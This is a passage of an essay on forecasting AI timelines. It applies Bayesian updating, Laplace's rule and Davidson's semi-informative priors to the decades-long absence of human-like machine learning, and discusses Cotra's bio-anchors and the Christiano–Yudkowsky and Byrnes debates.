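| Arrives later (rows two and three) | 40% | 67% |
| Arrives ever (rows one to three) | 80% | 67% |

In symbols, if T is the year of arrival and t is any year after 2026,

P(T = t | T > 2026) = P(T = t) / P(T > 2026)

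The denominator is the same for every future year, so it cancels when she compares two of them. In 1956 she thought arrival after 2036 was three times as probable as arrival in the decade before, and "later" twice as probable as "never". She should still think both. The encyclopedia justifies using a common factor on the grounds that evidence compatible with two possibilities cannot distinguish between them, so someone who was twice as confident in one as in the other should remain so.

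In the table, the probability that human-like learning will ever arrive has fallen from 80% to 67%, as a sceptic would expect, but the probability that it will arrive in the following ten years has risen from 10% to 17%, which most people do not expect.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied how people handle this combination. They asked students to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. After four empty drawers, the probability that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, the same change as in the 1956 forecast. The probability that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. In general, with n drawers, a starting probability L₀ and i empty drawers so far,

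probability it is in the desk = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

probability it is in the next drawer = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

As i grows, the first number falls and the second rises. Each student also answered a problem with the same mathematics, about waiting for a late-night bus that might have stopped running. None of the 61 students got the numbers right. The long-run chance fell in 35 students' answers, but the chance for the next step also rose in only 12 of those.

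Their most common mistake was to hold one of the two numbers constant. Some insisted that the letter had an 80% chance of being in the desk, however many drawers were empty. Others kept the chance for each unopened drawer at 10%, so the chance for the whole desk fell 10 points with each empty drawer. People make similar mistakes about AI when they treat either the chance of eventual success or the chance per decade as a fixed property of the problem, when both depend on what the forecaster knows.

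Falk and colleagues then drew the desk with ten equally likely drawers, two of them locked, to show where the 20% was. In a second survey with this version, 56% of the answers were right. But none of the same 109 people solved the bus problem that followed. It seems harder to see that an uneventful wait rules out possibilities than that an empty drawer does.

Anyone who was certain in 1956 that human-like machine learning would eventually arrive would have to be just as certain today, because its absence so far cannot lower a probability that started at 100%. Falk and colleagues discuss a story with the same feature, in which Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each time he breaks a bust and finds no pearl, he remains certain that it is in one of the others.

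### What seventy years teach about difficulty

The 1956 forecast is only a list of dates, but people usually base such dates on how hard they think the problem is. Seventy years without success can greatly change their view of that difficulty.

A second forecaster in 1956 might consider three possibilities for the annual chance of arrival, meaning the chance that human-like learning arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The annual chance is 10% if the problem is easy, 2% if it is moderately hard, and 0.2% if it is very hard. She has no idea which is right, so she gives each a probability of one third. For an annual chance p, the probability of seventy years without success is (1 − p)⁷⁰.

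| Annual chance | Weight in 1956 | Probability of 70 years without success | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.3% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 33.3% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.2% | 33.3% | 87% | 78% |

To get the last column, she multiplies each starting weight by the probability beside it and divides each product by their total, 37%. Her average annual chance was 4.1% in 1956 and is now 0.6%.

The evidence favours "very hard" over "easy" by nearly 1,400 to 1, which all but rules out the view that human-like learning always had a 10% chance of arriving each year. But it favours "very hard" over "moderately hard" by less than 4 to 1, so someone who started with good reasons to prefer the moderate view, at odds of 4 to 1 or more, would still prefer it.

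### Why the two results agree

In the first example, the absence of human-like learning did not change the relative odds of future dates, but it made arrival in the next decade more likely. In the second, it reduced the annual chance of arrival to about a seventh. These results are consistent because "the next decade" refers to different decades in 1956 and in 2026.

In 1956, the second forecaster gives a 28% chance of arrival in the next ten years, 1957 to 1966. In 2026, she gives a 5.6% chance for the next ten years, 2027 to 2036. If asked in 1956 about 2027 to 2036, she would have said 2.1%, because someone would almost certainly have solved an easy problem long before then. Nearly all the chance of success in that decade therefore came from the cases where the problem was harder.

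When 2026 ends without success, she can divide the 2.1% by the 37% of her original probability that is left, which gives 5.6%. She gets the same figure if she calculates the chance of success in the next ten years from her new weights for the three difficulties. For the decade after, from 2037 to 2046, her probability rises from 1.8% to 4.8%. She thought in 1956 that success was about 1.16 times as probable in the earlier decade as in the later one, and she still thinks so after seventy years of failure.

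In 1956 she had already worked out what she would conclude about the problem's difficulty if human-like machine learning had not arrived by 2026, and she had set her probabilities for the 2030s accordingly. When it had not arrived by 2026, she used the prediction she had made for that case.

The 5.6% depends heavily on her starting weights. If she had left out the possibility of a 0.2% annual chance and divided her confidence equally between the other two, her average annual chance would now be 2%, and her chance of arrival by 2036 would be 18%. She also assumed that a year of research in 1960 was as likely to succeed as a year in 2026, although far more people now work on the problem, with far more computers.

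Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a more careful forecast of this kind. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the effort going into AI research and whether AGI existed yet, and asked what that person should believe. By AGI he meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He gave starting weights to rival assumptions about difficulty and adjusted them for the years of failure, much as in the table above. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

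Davidson concluded that the failure so far is "not strong evidence" for a low chance of AGI by 2036. In his framework, an estimate below about 5% would have to come mainly from believing, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The second forecaster's result fits this, since she is pessimistic about the next decade mostly because she gave a third of her confidence to an annual chance of 0.2%.

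### Counting the same years twice

The second forecaster's 0.6% already accounts for the field's seventy years of failure, so lowering it again for the same reason would count those years twice. Repeating the whole calculation from her new weights would lower the annual chance to 0.33% and the chance of arrival by 2036 from 5.6% to 3.2%, which would be the right figures if the field had failed for 140 years.

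This mistake is more common when one person gives a forecast today and another objects that people have been trying since 1956. Davidson's 8% already accounts for the failure up to the end of 2020, so a reader who lowers it because of those decades counts them twice. Only the years since then are new evidence. Similarly, Patel knew that no existing model learned on the job when he estimated that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. An objector can still argue that he gave that history too little weight.

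The objection is fairer when a forecast comes from a method that ignores the past. For example, an engineer might list the parts that seem to be missing, guess how long each will take and add up the guesses. One can check this method by asking what it would have predicted in 1970 or 1990. If it would have given a high chance of success by now, the absence counts against the method, and the engineer should lower the forecast once.

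Another error is to infer "not soon" from "not by now". The first forecaster gave the years from 2027 to 2036 a quarter of her probability for "later", which left that decade at 17%. If she had given it three quarters, the decade would now stand at 50%. Seventy years without success are compatible with either figure, so anyone who says "not soon" has to defend a view about how difficult the problem is, or about how the chance of success changes from year to year. The second forecaster has such a view and can reasonably say that arrival by 2036 is improbable, but the absence of the machines today is not by itself a reason to prefer her view to a more hopeful one.

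Optimists make the reverse error when they use the slogan to dismiss the absence altogether. How much the absence should lower their confidence depends on how much probability they had put on the years that have now passed. Imagine two more people in 1956 who, like the first forecaster, give human-like learning an 80% chance of arriving eventually. One puts 5 of those 80 points on arrival before the end of 2026, and the other puts 70. Once 2026 ends without it, the first person's chance that it will ever arrive falls only from 80% to 79%, so he can nearly ignore the absence. The second person's falls from 80% to 33%. She may now feel that 10 points for "later" was too few, but she cannot raise that number in hindsight and also claim that she learned nothing from the seventy years.

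## Asking whether anyone could have found it already

As with the fossil expedition, how much the years of failure count as evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed. The search here is AI research, so it matters how many people have looked for a better way of learning, what they had the resources to test, and whether they tried different approaches.

The best argument for treating the absence as evidence is that if a much better learning method were within reach, someone would have found it. A machine that could learn any office job from a few corrections would have customers in nearly every business in the world. Some of the richest companies in history are competing to build one, and if one of them overlooked a promising idea, a rival would have every reason to pursue it. Researchers can also test many new learning methods on a small scale for very little money. Since nobody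 has found a much better method, one is probably not within reach. People reason the same way when they assume that a cheap house that has been on the market for a year isn't a bargain, because someone would have bought it if it were.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes lists this among the objections to his view that a far more powerful kind of AI is still undiscovered. He calls it a classic rebuttal in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and refers to Christiano's 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI might wipe out humanity.

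### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript of a debate about how abruptly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected AI to become more useful in fairly small steps, because companies would spend heavily on every technology that matters, and things are easier to improve when little has been spent on them. Yudkowsky suggested that a system might hardly work at all until someone told its builders about one missing trick, such as batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a neural network within a steady range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but thought it would not happen to the leading projects, because they "have picked the low hanging fruit". He put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and expected it to grow to something like trillions.

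If he is right, one overlooked idea is unlikely to suddenly turn today's models into human-like learners. But that doesn't settle when human-like learning will arrive. Small improvements could still produce it in five years if they come quickly or there isn't far to go.

Yudkowsky answered that very little of the money in a field may go to the idea that turns out to matter. He said advances often come from places where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of what the world was spending on ways to travel. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, other companies were spending billions on better software. But according to Yudkowsky, no other team of about fifteen people with access to a large company's chips was trying to build anything similar. He allowed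 that AGI might come from the most crowded part of the field, but he saw no reason to assume it would.

In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated how big the jump in Go had been. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for faster hardware and some exaggeration in the ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years, and admitted that this was a lot more than the five he had started with. He attributed the jump to extremely little investment in Go beforehand. Individual programmers had set the standard until a large laboratory started working on it.

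Both men can therefore accept that a poorly funded search may miss ten years' worth of progress that someone else could then make. They disagree about whether the most important steps in AI will be poorly funded too. Christiano also distinguished between discoveries missed because nobody was working on the problem and those missed because people were looking in slightly the wrong place. Lack of interest explains Go well. It may once have explained the lack of human-like learning, but it is a poor explanation now that Patel and Sutskever have discussed the problem in public and start-ups are selling remedies. Anyone who thinks a much better method is within reach today has to argue that most of the people searching for one are looking in the wrong place.

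### A rough version should come first

One reader of Byrnes's essay, whom others in the discussion call Ryan, thinks Byrnes answered a weak form of the objection. In Ryan's stronger form, people will have a worse version of a new method before the complete one. The worse version will waste computation, so it will first become useful on very large clusters of chips, and its developers may combine it with language models. Byrnes expects that a single gaming graphics card will eventually be enough to train a superintelligence. Ryan replies that more than a year before then, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

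Researchers don't have to find the exact method for human-like learning at first, which makes it much easier to find. A crude approximation would already be valuable, and they would then improve it. So if they have searched for a long time without finding even a crude approximation, that is stronger evidence that the full method is out of reach.

Another commenter supports Ryan by arguing that evolution keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain's way of learning must be made up of many parts that were useful before the rest existed. A third commenter replies that this may not help people who copy the brain. Steam engines developed from cruder machines that all worked, but someone who takes apart a modern one and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes also expects his new paradigm to look unimpressive until it is nearly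 finished.

Ryan's version seems better, but it counts against early arrival only if rough forms of human-like learning are missing. Retraining in Continual-ARC made a small model measurably better at puzzles with rules it had never seen. If that is a crude form of human-like learning, researchers have already found one.

### A brain's worth of computation

The best-documented use of the "someone would have found it" argument comes from Ajeya Cotra. In 2020, as a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, she wrote a draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology that she called anchors. One of these, the lifetime anchor, is the hypothesis that training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs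 while a person grows up.

Byrnes works through it in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ of these a second, and growing up takes 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, then the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. That gives 10²⁷ FLOP. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, arrives at the same figure but reports the median in Cotra's calculation as about 10²⁸. Byrnes says she later ruled out very small amounts of compute, which may explain the difference. Cotra gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

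One reason to doubt the hypothesis was that it did not fit what researchers knew about how much computation deep neural networks need. The other was that nobody had yet trained a transformative model. In 2019 DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, and Cotra wrote that companies could have paid $30 million to $1 billion for much larger runs if these would produce a transformative model. She called the fact that they had not done so "a major point of evidence against" the hypothesis.

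Suppose, as an invented example, that the requirement is as likely to be above 10²⁷ FLOP as below it, and has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1,000 of that figure. On a bell curve of that width, there was a 9% chance that AlphaStar's computation would have been enough, and a 37% chance that 10²⁶ FLOP would have been, which is about what $1 billion could buy in 2020. Someone certain that companies would have succeeded if they could afford the required amount would set that 37% to zero and rescale the rest. The median would then rise from 10²⁷ to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

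Byrnes in effect objected to the word "certainly". His post assumes that the brain uses a learning algorithm very different from deep neural networks, and that nobody knows it yet. He writes that "People can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist", so on that assumption companies could not have run it however much computation they had.

The two arguments bear on different hypotheses:

- If a lifetime's worth of computation is enough with methods that researchers already know or could easily adapt, someone should have trained a transformative model by now, and Cotra's observation counts heavily against this.
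- If that much computation is enough only with a method nobody has discovered, the lack of such a model is what anyone would expect, and her observation counts against this only as far as someone should have discovered the method by then.

Byrnes's reply therefore defends his hypothesis against most, but not all, of Cotra's argument. If there was a 30% chance that someone would have discovered the method by 2020, there was a 70% chance that no one would have, and the hypothesis should become slightly less probable relative to rivals that made the method's absence certain. If the chance of discovery was 90%, the hypothesis should become much less probable relative to them. He acknowledges that Cotra had rejected his assumptions when she wrote the report, so they were mostly answering different questions.

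Companies have since run something close to the experiment. Byrnes puts the computation for OpenAI's GPT-4, most of which probably took place in 2022, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is twenty times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, and it produced a very capable model that did not keep learning once in use. A lifetime's worth of computation is evidently not enough for human-like learning with the methods used to train GPT-4. Cotra's full version of the anchor multiplies the lifetime figure by 1,000, and GPT-4 used only a fiftieth of that total, so it does not refute the full version. Neither version is evidence about methods that nobody has tried.

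Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says that Cotra's report predicted the AI boom and that most of its assumptions held up against its critics, but that its central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The essay cites a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Faster growth brings the date forward for every anchor, so it doesn't support the lifetime anchor in particular.

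### What an attempt costs

Ryan also argued the other side in his comments. A sceptical reader had written that if language models stall, there is no compelling reason to expect a better paradigm within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm. Ryan replied that computation on the scale of a human lifetime has only recently become cheap. He put a lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and said in mid-2025 that this much computation cost roughly $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later.

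His figure of $200,000 for 2025 looks slightly low. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives a price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2020, from Cotra's report, and 10¹⁸ for 2023, from the research group Epoch. Epoch's figure assumes that chips run at full speed. If they run at 40% of that speed in practice, Ryan's lifetime of computation would have cost about $750,000 in 2023 and, at the rate of decline he expects, about $350,000 in 2025. That is close enough to his figure for his argument to hold. The table uses Cotra's price for 2020 and Ryan's prices for the other years.

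| Amount of computation | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² FLOP (Byrnes's guess for the new paradigm) | $200,000 | $13,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (a lifetime, according to Ryan) | $3 million | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (a lifetime, according to Cotra) | $10 million | $670,000 | $100,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Cotra's lifetime with the factor of 1,000) | $10 billion | $670 million | $100 million |

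Developing a new method takes many runs, most of which fail. Before about 2010, nobody could have done a hundred runs at Ryan's scale. In 2020 they would have cost $300 million, which a few companies, but no university, could have spent on a promising idea. By 2025 the cost had fallen to between $20 million and $35 million. So if a method's advantage appears only at the scale of a brain, nobody really tried it for most of the seventy years since 1956. The lack of success in those years is therefore weak evidence against such a method arriving later.

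This helps Ryan's case more than Byrnes's. Byrnes expects his paradigm to need a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, which is less than DeepMind used on AlphaStar. In 2020 a run of that size cost about as much as a good engineer's salary, and companies could have paid for hundreds. The less computation a human-like learner needs, the longer companies have had enough to train one, and the more its absence needs another explanation. Byrnes's explanation is that the idea is hard to find.

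Ryan drew only a modest conclusion from cheap computation. When the sceptical reader asked why a single lifetime should be the standard, given that evolution used far more data, he said both comparisons deserved some weight. He thought these considerations alone should not lead anyone to put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%, and his own figure was around 20% if present progress fizzles out.

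### The brain, the Riemann hypothesis and the suitcase

Byrnes considers the human brain his strongest reply to the claim that someone would have found a better method. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and he believes it is more or less one general learning algorithm that starts from a random state. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into software that does whatever people can do. So there is a powerful learning method that nobody knows how to write down.

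The human brain shows that human-like learning is physically possible on about 20 watts. This rules out one explanation for its absence in machines, that no such learner could exist, so it should raise anyone's probability that machines will eventually learn this way. But it doesn't help us tell whether that will happen in 2030 or 2130, because human brains would be the same in either case. Birds likewise showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but people still failed to fly for centuries.

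Byrnes adds that the brain's algorithm has to be simple enough to fit into the human genome, but a short description can still take a long time to find. Ryan says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, even though they took many years of research to develop. Another commenter estimates that only about a megabyte of DNA codes for the brain, but points out that this does not mean anyone can read it. Byrnes himself says that many mathematical proofs look elegant afterwards but took a lot of work to discover. He also says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the brain learns. That is a reason to think the problem is hard, which supports his opponents' case at least as much as his own.

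Byrnes uses the Riemann hypothesis to show that a large reward does not guarantee a solution. A proof had long carried a $1 million prize and lasting fame, but nobody had found one when he published the essay in June 2025. His explanation is "I guess it's hard." That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks rewards always work. But sceptics say the same about human-like learning, so in using this example Byrnes accepts that long failure suggests difficulty.

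Byrnes cited a problem that had been open since 1859 as one that a rich prize had not been enough to solve. About seventeen months later, in November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that it had been proved. If the proof holds up, anyone who took 166 years of failure as a sign that the problem would stay open for decades more was wrong. One case can't establish a rule, but Byrnes chose this one before he knew the outcome, which makes it better evidence than an example picked in hindsight. An AI model also helped with the proof, and no such model had been available for most of the problem's history. Past failures are a poor guide when someone with new abilities joins the search, and AI researchers now have the same kind of help.

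His other examples are wheeled suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and the original Bitcoin, all of which people could have made many years earlier. Byrnes concedes that such cases are rather rare among technologies with a great deal of money at stake. Wheeled suitcases show that a simple and useful idea can go unnoticed, but presumably few engineers had the job of rethinking luggage, so this case resembles Go before DeepMind took an interest. It would be a stronger counterexample if thousands of well-paid people had spent years trying to make luggage easier to move. Causal inference, which he mentions only briefly, is a better counterexample. By his account, confusion about how to draw conclusions about causes was widespread for decades, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. Researchers in many fields needed that framework and had good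 reason to look for it.

Byrnes describes nuclear chain reactions as only arguably an example, because they had to wait for advances in nuclear physics. He asks whether AI might also depend on some understanding that researchers don't yet have. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932 and produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942. Before 1932, the lack of a reactor was no evidence about how hard one would be to build, because nobody was in a position to try. In the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, Christiano calls nuclear weapons the "outer limit" of what looks plausible to him for AI, and says that even the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. Nuclear chain reactions show that missing knowledge can delay everything that depends on it, and that progress can be quick once it is found. The example doesn't help to decide whether AI research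 is missing such knowledge, or how long it would take to find.

### Counting independent attempts

These disagreements come down to how many real attempts there have been and how different they were. Suppose a better learning method is findable, in the sense that each serious attempt has a 10% chance of finding it. If there are n independent attempts, then

P(all fail) = (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding the method, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 12%, so if the method were findable, it would be surprising that nobody had found it. But attempts are independent only if the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. When ten teams build on the same wrong idea, they all fail together, so they count as one attempt. If 20 teams build on only two ideas, ten on each, the chance that they all fail is 81%.

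The table shows how this changes the opinion of someone who began with a 50% chance that the method was findable and a 50% chance that no attempt so far could have succeeded.

| Independent attempts | Chance that all fail if the method is findable | Chance afterwards that it was findable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 11% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% |
| 2 | 81% | 45% |

The 10% is invented, and it matters as much as the number of attempts. If each attempt has only a 2% chance of success, 20 independent attempts will all fail 67% of the time. The last column also covers only attempts people have already made. Cheaper chips or a discovery in another field might make a method feasible in 2029 that was out of reach in 2026.

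Spending on AI is a poor measure of the number of attempts to find a new way of learning, for the reason Yudkowsky gave about Go. Companies spent billions on better software, but that money did not fund twenty rivals to AlphaGo. Similarly, AI spending includes making language models cheaper to run and building practice environments for Excel, neither of which is such an attempt.

To measure how concentrated research is, one would have to sort researchers and budgets by approach, and neither Byrnes nor his critics do this. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says he once opened the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and had to scroll through 20 posts to find one that was neither about today's language models nor based on that assumption. This is evidence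 of a shared assumption, but among people who mostly study the risks of AI rather than design new learning methods. Byrnes also says that other researchers are working on alternatives with small experimental systems and publishing their results openly, and he expects the next paradigm to come from people like them.

The approaches of people who do work on learning seem to overlap. Trajectory's platform and the retraining in Continual-ARC both start from a finished language model, so if that starting point is wrong, both will fall short for the same reason. LeCun's models of the world and the attempts to explain the cortex start elsewhere, and Marcus's combination of neural networks with symbolic rules at least partly does too. So there are more than two ideas, but probably far fewer than twenty with enough money for large experiments. Five independent attempts is a reasonable guess, and their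 failure would lower the chance that the method was findable from 50% to 37%.

The history of the field makes a low number more plausible. Deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012, according to Byrnes, and today's kind of language model did not exist until 2018. Before then, researchers had no single dominant approach, but they could afford only small experiments. Now a few companies can afford enormous ones, but they use most of their computation for language models. The field has never tried many different approaches with a great deal of computation behind each.

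The count is higher for the narrower claim that some modest addition to a language model would produce human-like learning. Many people work on these models and have tried many additions, and customers would pay for one that worked. Their failure so far is a fairly good reason to doubt that an easy addition exists, even though they have had less than ten years. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a different method exists, because few people have had both the money and the desire to test one at scale.

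## Turning years without success into a forecast

Several forecasting rules estimate the chance of achieving human-like machine learning in, say, the next ten years from little more than the number of years that have passed without success. Those years are easy to count, whereas nobody knows exactly how many serious attempts there have been. Each rule also assumes something about how hard the problem looked at the start, and that assumption often affects the forecast more than the number of years does. The rules appeal to people who distrust arguments about brains and language models, because they seem to require no opinion about either.

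### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how confident that person should be that it will rise tomorrow. Three sunrises, for example, would not justify certainty. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and began by giving every value of p between 0 and 1 equal weight.

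For AI, each year is a trial, and success is the arrival of the machine. Every failure takes weight away from the high values of p, just as seventy years of failure took it away from "easy" in the earlier example with three levels of difficulty. After n failures, the average value of p is

P(success on the next trial) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If the next trial fails too, n rises by one and the chance falls a little further. The probability that the next m trials all fail is therefore

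(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. That leaves

P(at least one success in the next m trials) = m/(n + m + 1)

From the Dartmouth meeting in 1956 to the end of 2026 there were 70 years without success, so the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 10/81, or 12%. Someone who thinks serious attempts began only in 2012, when deep learning was starting to enter the mainstream of the field, counts 14 failures and gets 10/25, or 40%. The two forecasters may agree about everything AI can do today, since their forecasts differ only because they count different years as serious attempts.

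Davidson, whose AGI forecast came up earlier, began with this rule and found a worse problem. Before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. The researchers at Dartmouth should then have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on how long a trial lasts. It is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is.

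After seventy years without success, counting in months instead of years raises the probability for the next decade only from 12.3% to 12.5%. The early optimism of Laplace's rule still matters, though, because under the rule past failures are the only reason for doubt. In 1956, most people would also have had doubts because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

### Davidson's four inputs

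Davidson kept the repeated trials but let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes: the chance of success on the first trial, how quickly failures lower that chance, when to start counting, and what counts as a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures

P(success on the next trial) = 1/(N + n/v)

where v is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly the estimate falls. Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). The table gives this chance for the ten years from 2027 to 2036.

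| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Davidson's central choice for the probability of AGI in the first trial was 1/300. With one virtual success, this means an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years. Someone who expected to wait that long learns little from another 56 years of failure, so the starting date barely changes the forecast.

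The historical record gives good grounds for rejecting Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2. With that value, the probability of 70 years without success was 1/71, or 1.4%, and with a first-trial probability of 1/300 it was 81%. The likelihood ratio is more than 57 to 1 against Laplace's value, and still 14 to 1 if the count starts in 2012. But the record does little to distinguish between the lower values. It favours 1/1,000 over 1/100 by only about 1.6 to 1, although the forecasts from those two values differ by a factor of six.

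To choose among them, Davidson compared AGI with other things people have tried to achieve:

- He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that he had picked successes, he got a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
- Scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society, and he expected fewer than one success every twenty years among them, which suggests less than 1/100 for each.
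- Counting two past developments that transformed work and society as AGI might, he put the first-trial probability below 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any given year.

He called all four arguments weak but considered the first the most relevant. His preferred range was 1/1,000 to 1/100. To get a much higher forecast from the same framework, a critic has to explain why AGI, or human-like learning, should have looked easier in 1956 than these comparisons suggest.

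The number of virtual successes represents how sure the forecaster was at the start about the problem's difficulty. Suppose she starts with a chance of 1/100 a year and then sees 100 years of failure. With one virtual success, her estimate falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, which would suit someone who had seen many similar projects and was confident about what to expect. With a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1,100, which would suit someone who had thought the problem was either very easy or nearly impossible. Davidson preferred values between a half and one.

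He mostly started counting from 1956 but also tried 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy hardware as fast as his colleague's central estimate for the brain. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the later start raised the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. He also considered 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since then equally lowered the chance to 0.22%. Because less was invented in a Bronze Age year than in a year in the 1990s, he also tried weighting the years by technological progress. The years before 1956 then counted as 139 modern years, and the chance rose to 3.1%.

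### Counting research instead of years

A calendar year is an awkward unit when the field is growing, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done. He used percentages because each advance tends to take more work than the last, and because he had no idea whether AGI would need ten times as much research as people had done so far or ten thousand times as much.

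American research as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930, and AI research, judging by published papers, by about 11%. At those rates, AI research goes through as many 1% steps in one year as American research does in about two and a half. So the 64 years to 2020 count as about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, about double the figure for calendar years. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, but the future chances matter more when the starting estimate is low.

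For computation, a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone had used to develop an AI system. Davidson needed to compare the effect of such an increase with that of a step in research. He based one estimate on image recognition, where better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half doublings in efficiency, while total research had roughly doubled once. He also tried estimates based on the computation in a human lifetime and in the whole of evolution. His central figure for computation was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to a late starting date.

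He initially gave 30% of the weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. This produced his final estimates of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, at least by his definition. With five of the sixteen years gone, the estimate for 2036 drops to 4.6%.

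His forecast of growth in training computation went out of date quickly. GPT-3, the largest system he considered, had used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In his conservative scenario, falling prices and a training budget of $100 million would raise that about 2,000-fold by 2036. Byrnes estimates that GPT-4 had used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3 by about 2022. Counted in 1% increases, more than half of the growth this scenario spread over 16 years had happened in about two. Both the failures and the remaining chances therefore came faster than the scenario allowed, so anyone who believes that computation drives progress would need to recalculate his 2021 figures before using them.

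Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) says the result depends most on the comparison groups and the upward adjustments for researchers and computation. It concludes that AGI this century is at least plausible, which is a much weaker claim than any particular percentage. It also repeats Davidson's warning that the framework leaves out how close present systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since AI was plainly not close. Now that a model has matched people at learning unfamiliar games, it is less clear that the omission makes the figures too high.

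His figures are for AGI, which by his definition must be able to learn a new job. Human-like learning should therefore arrive no later than AGI, and probably has a somewhat higher chance of arriving in any given period.

### Is research a series of trials?

The obvious objection to assuming a constant chance of success per trial is that AGI was less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1987. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however long they tried, because they lacked the technology it depended on. By the time Thomas Edison was testing one filament after another, each test had roughly the same chance of success, so the assumption fits his workshop fairly well but not the whole history of lighting.

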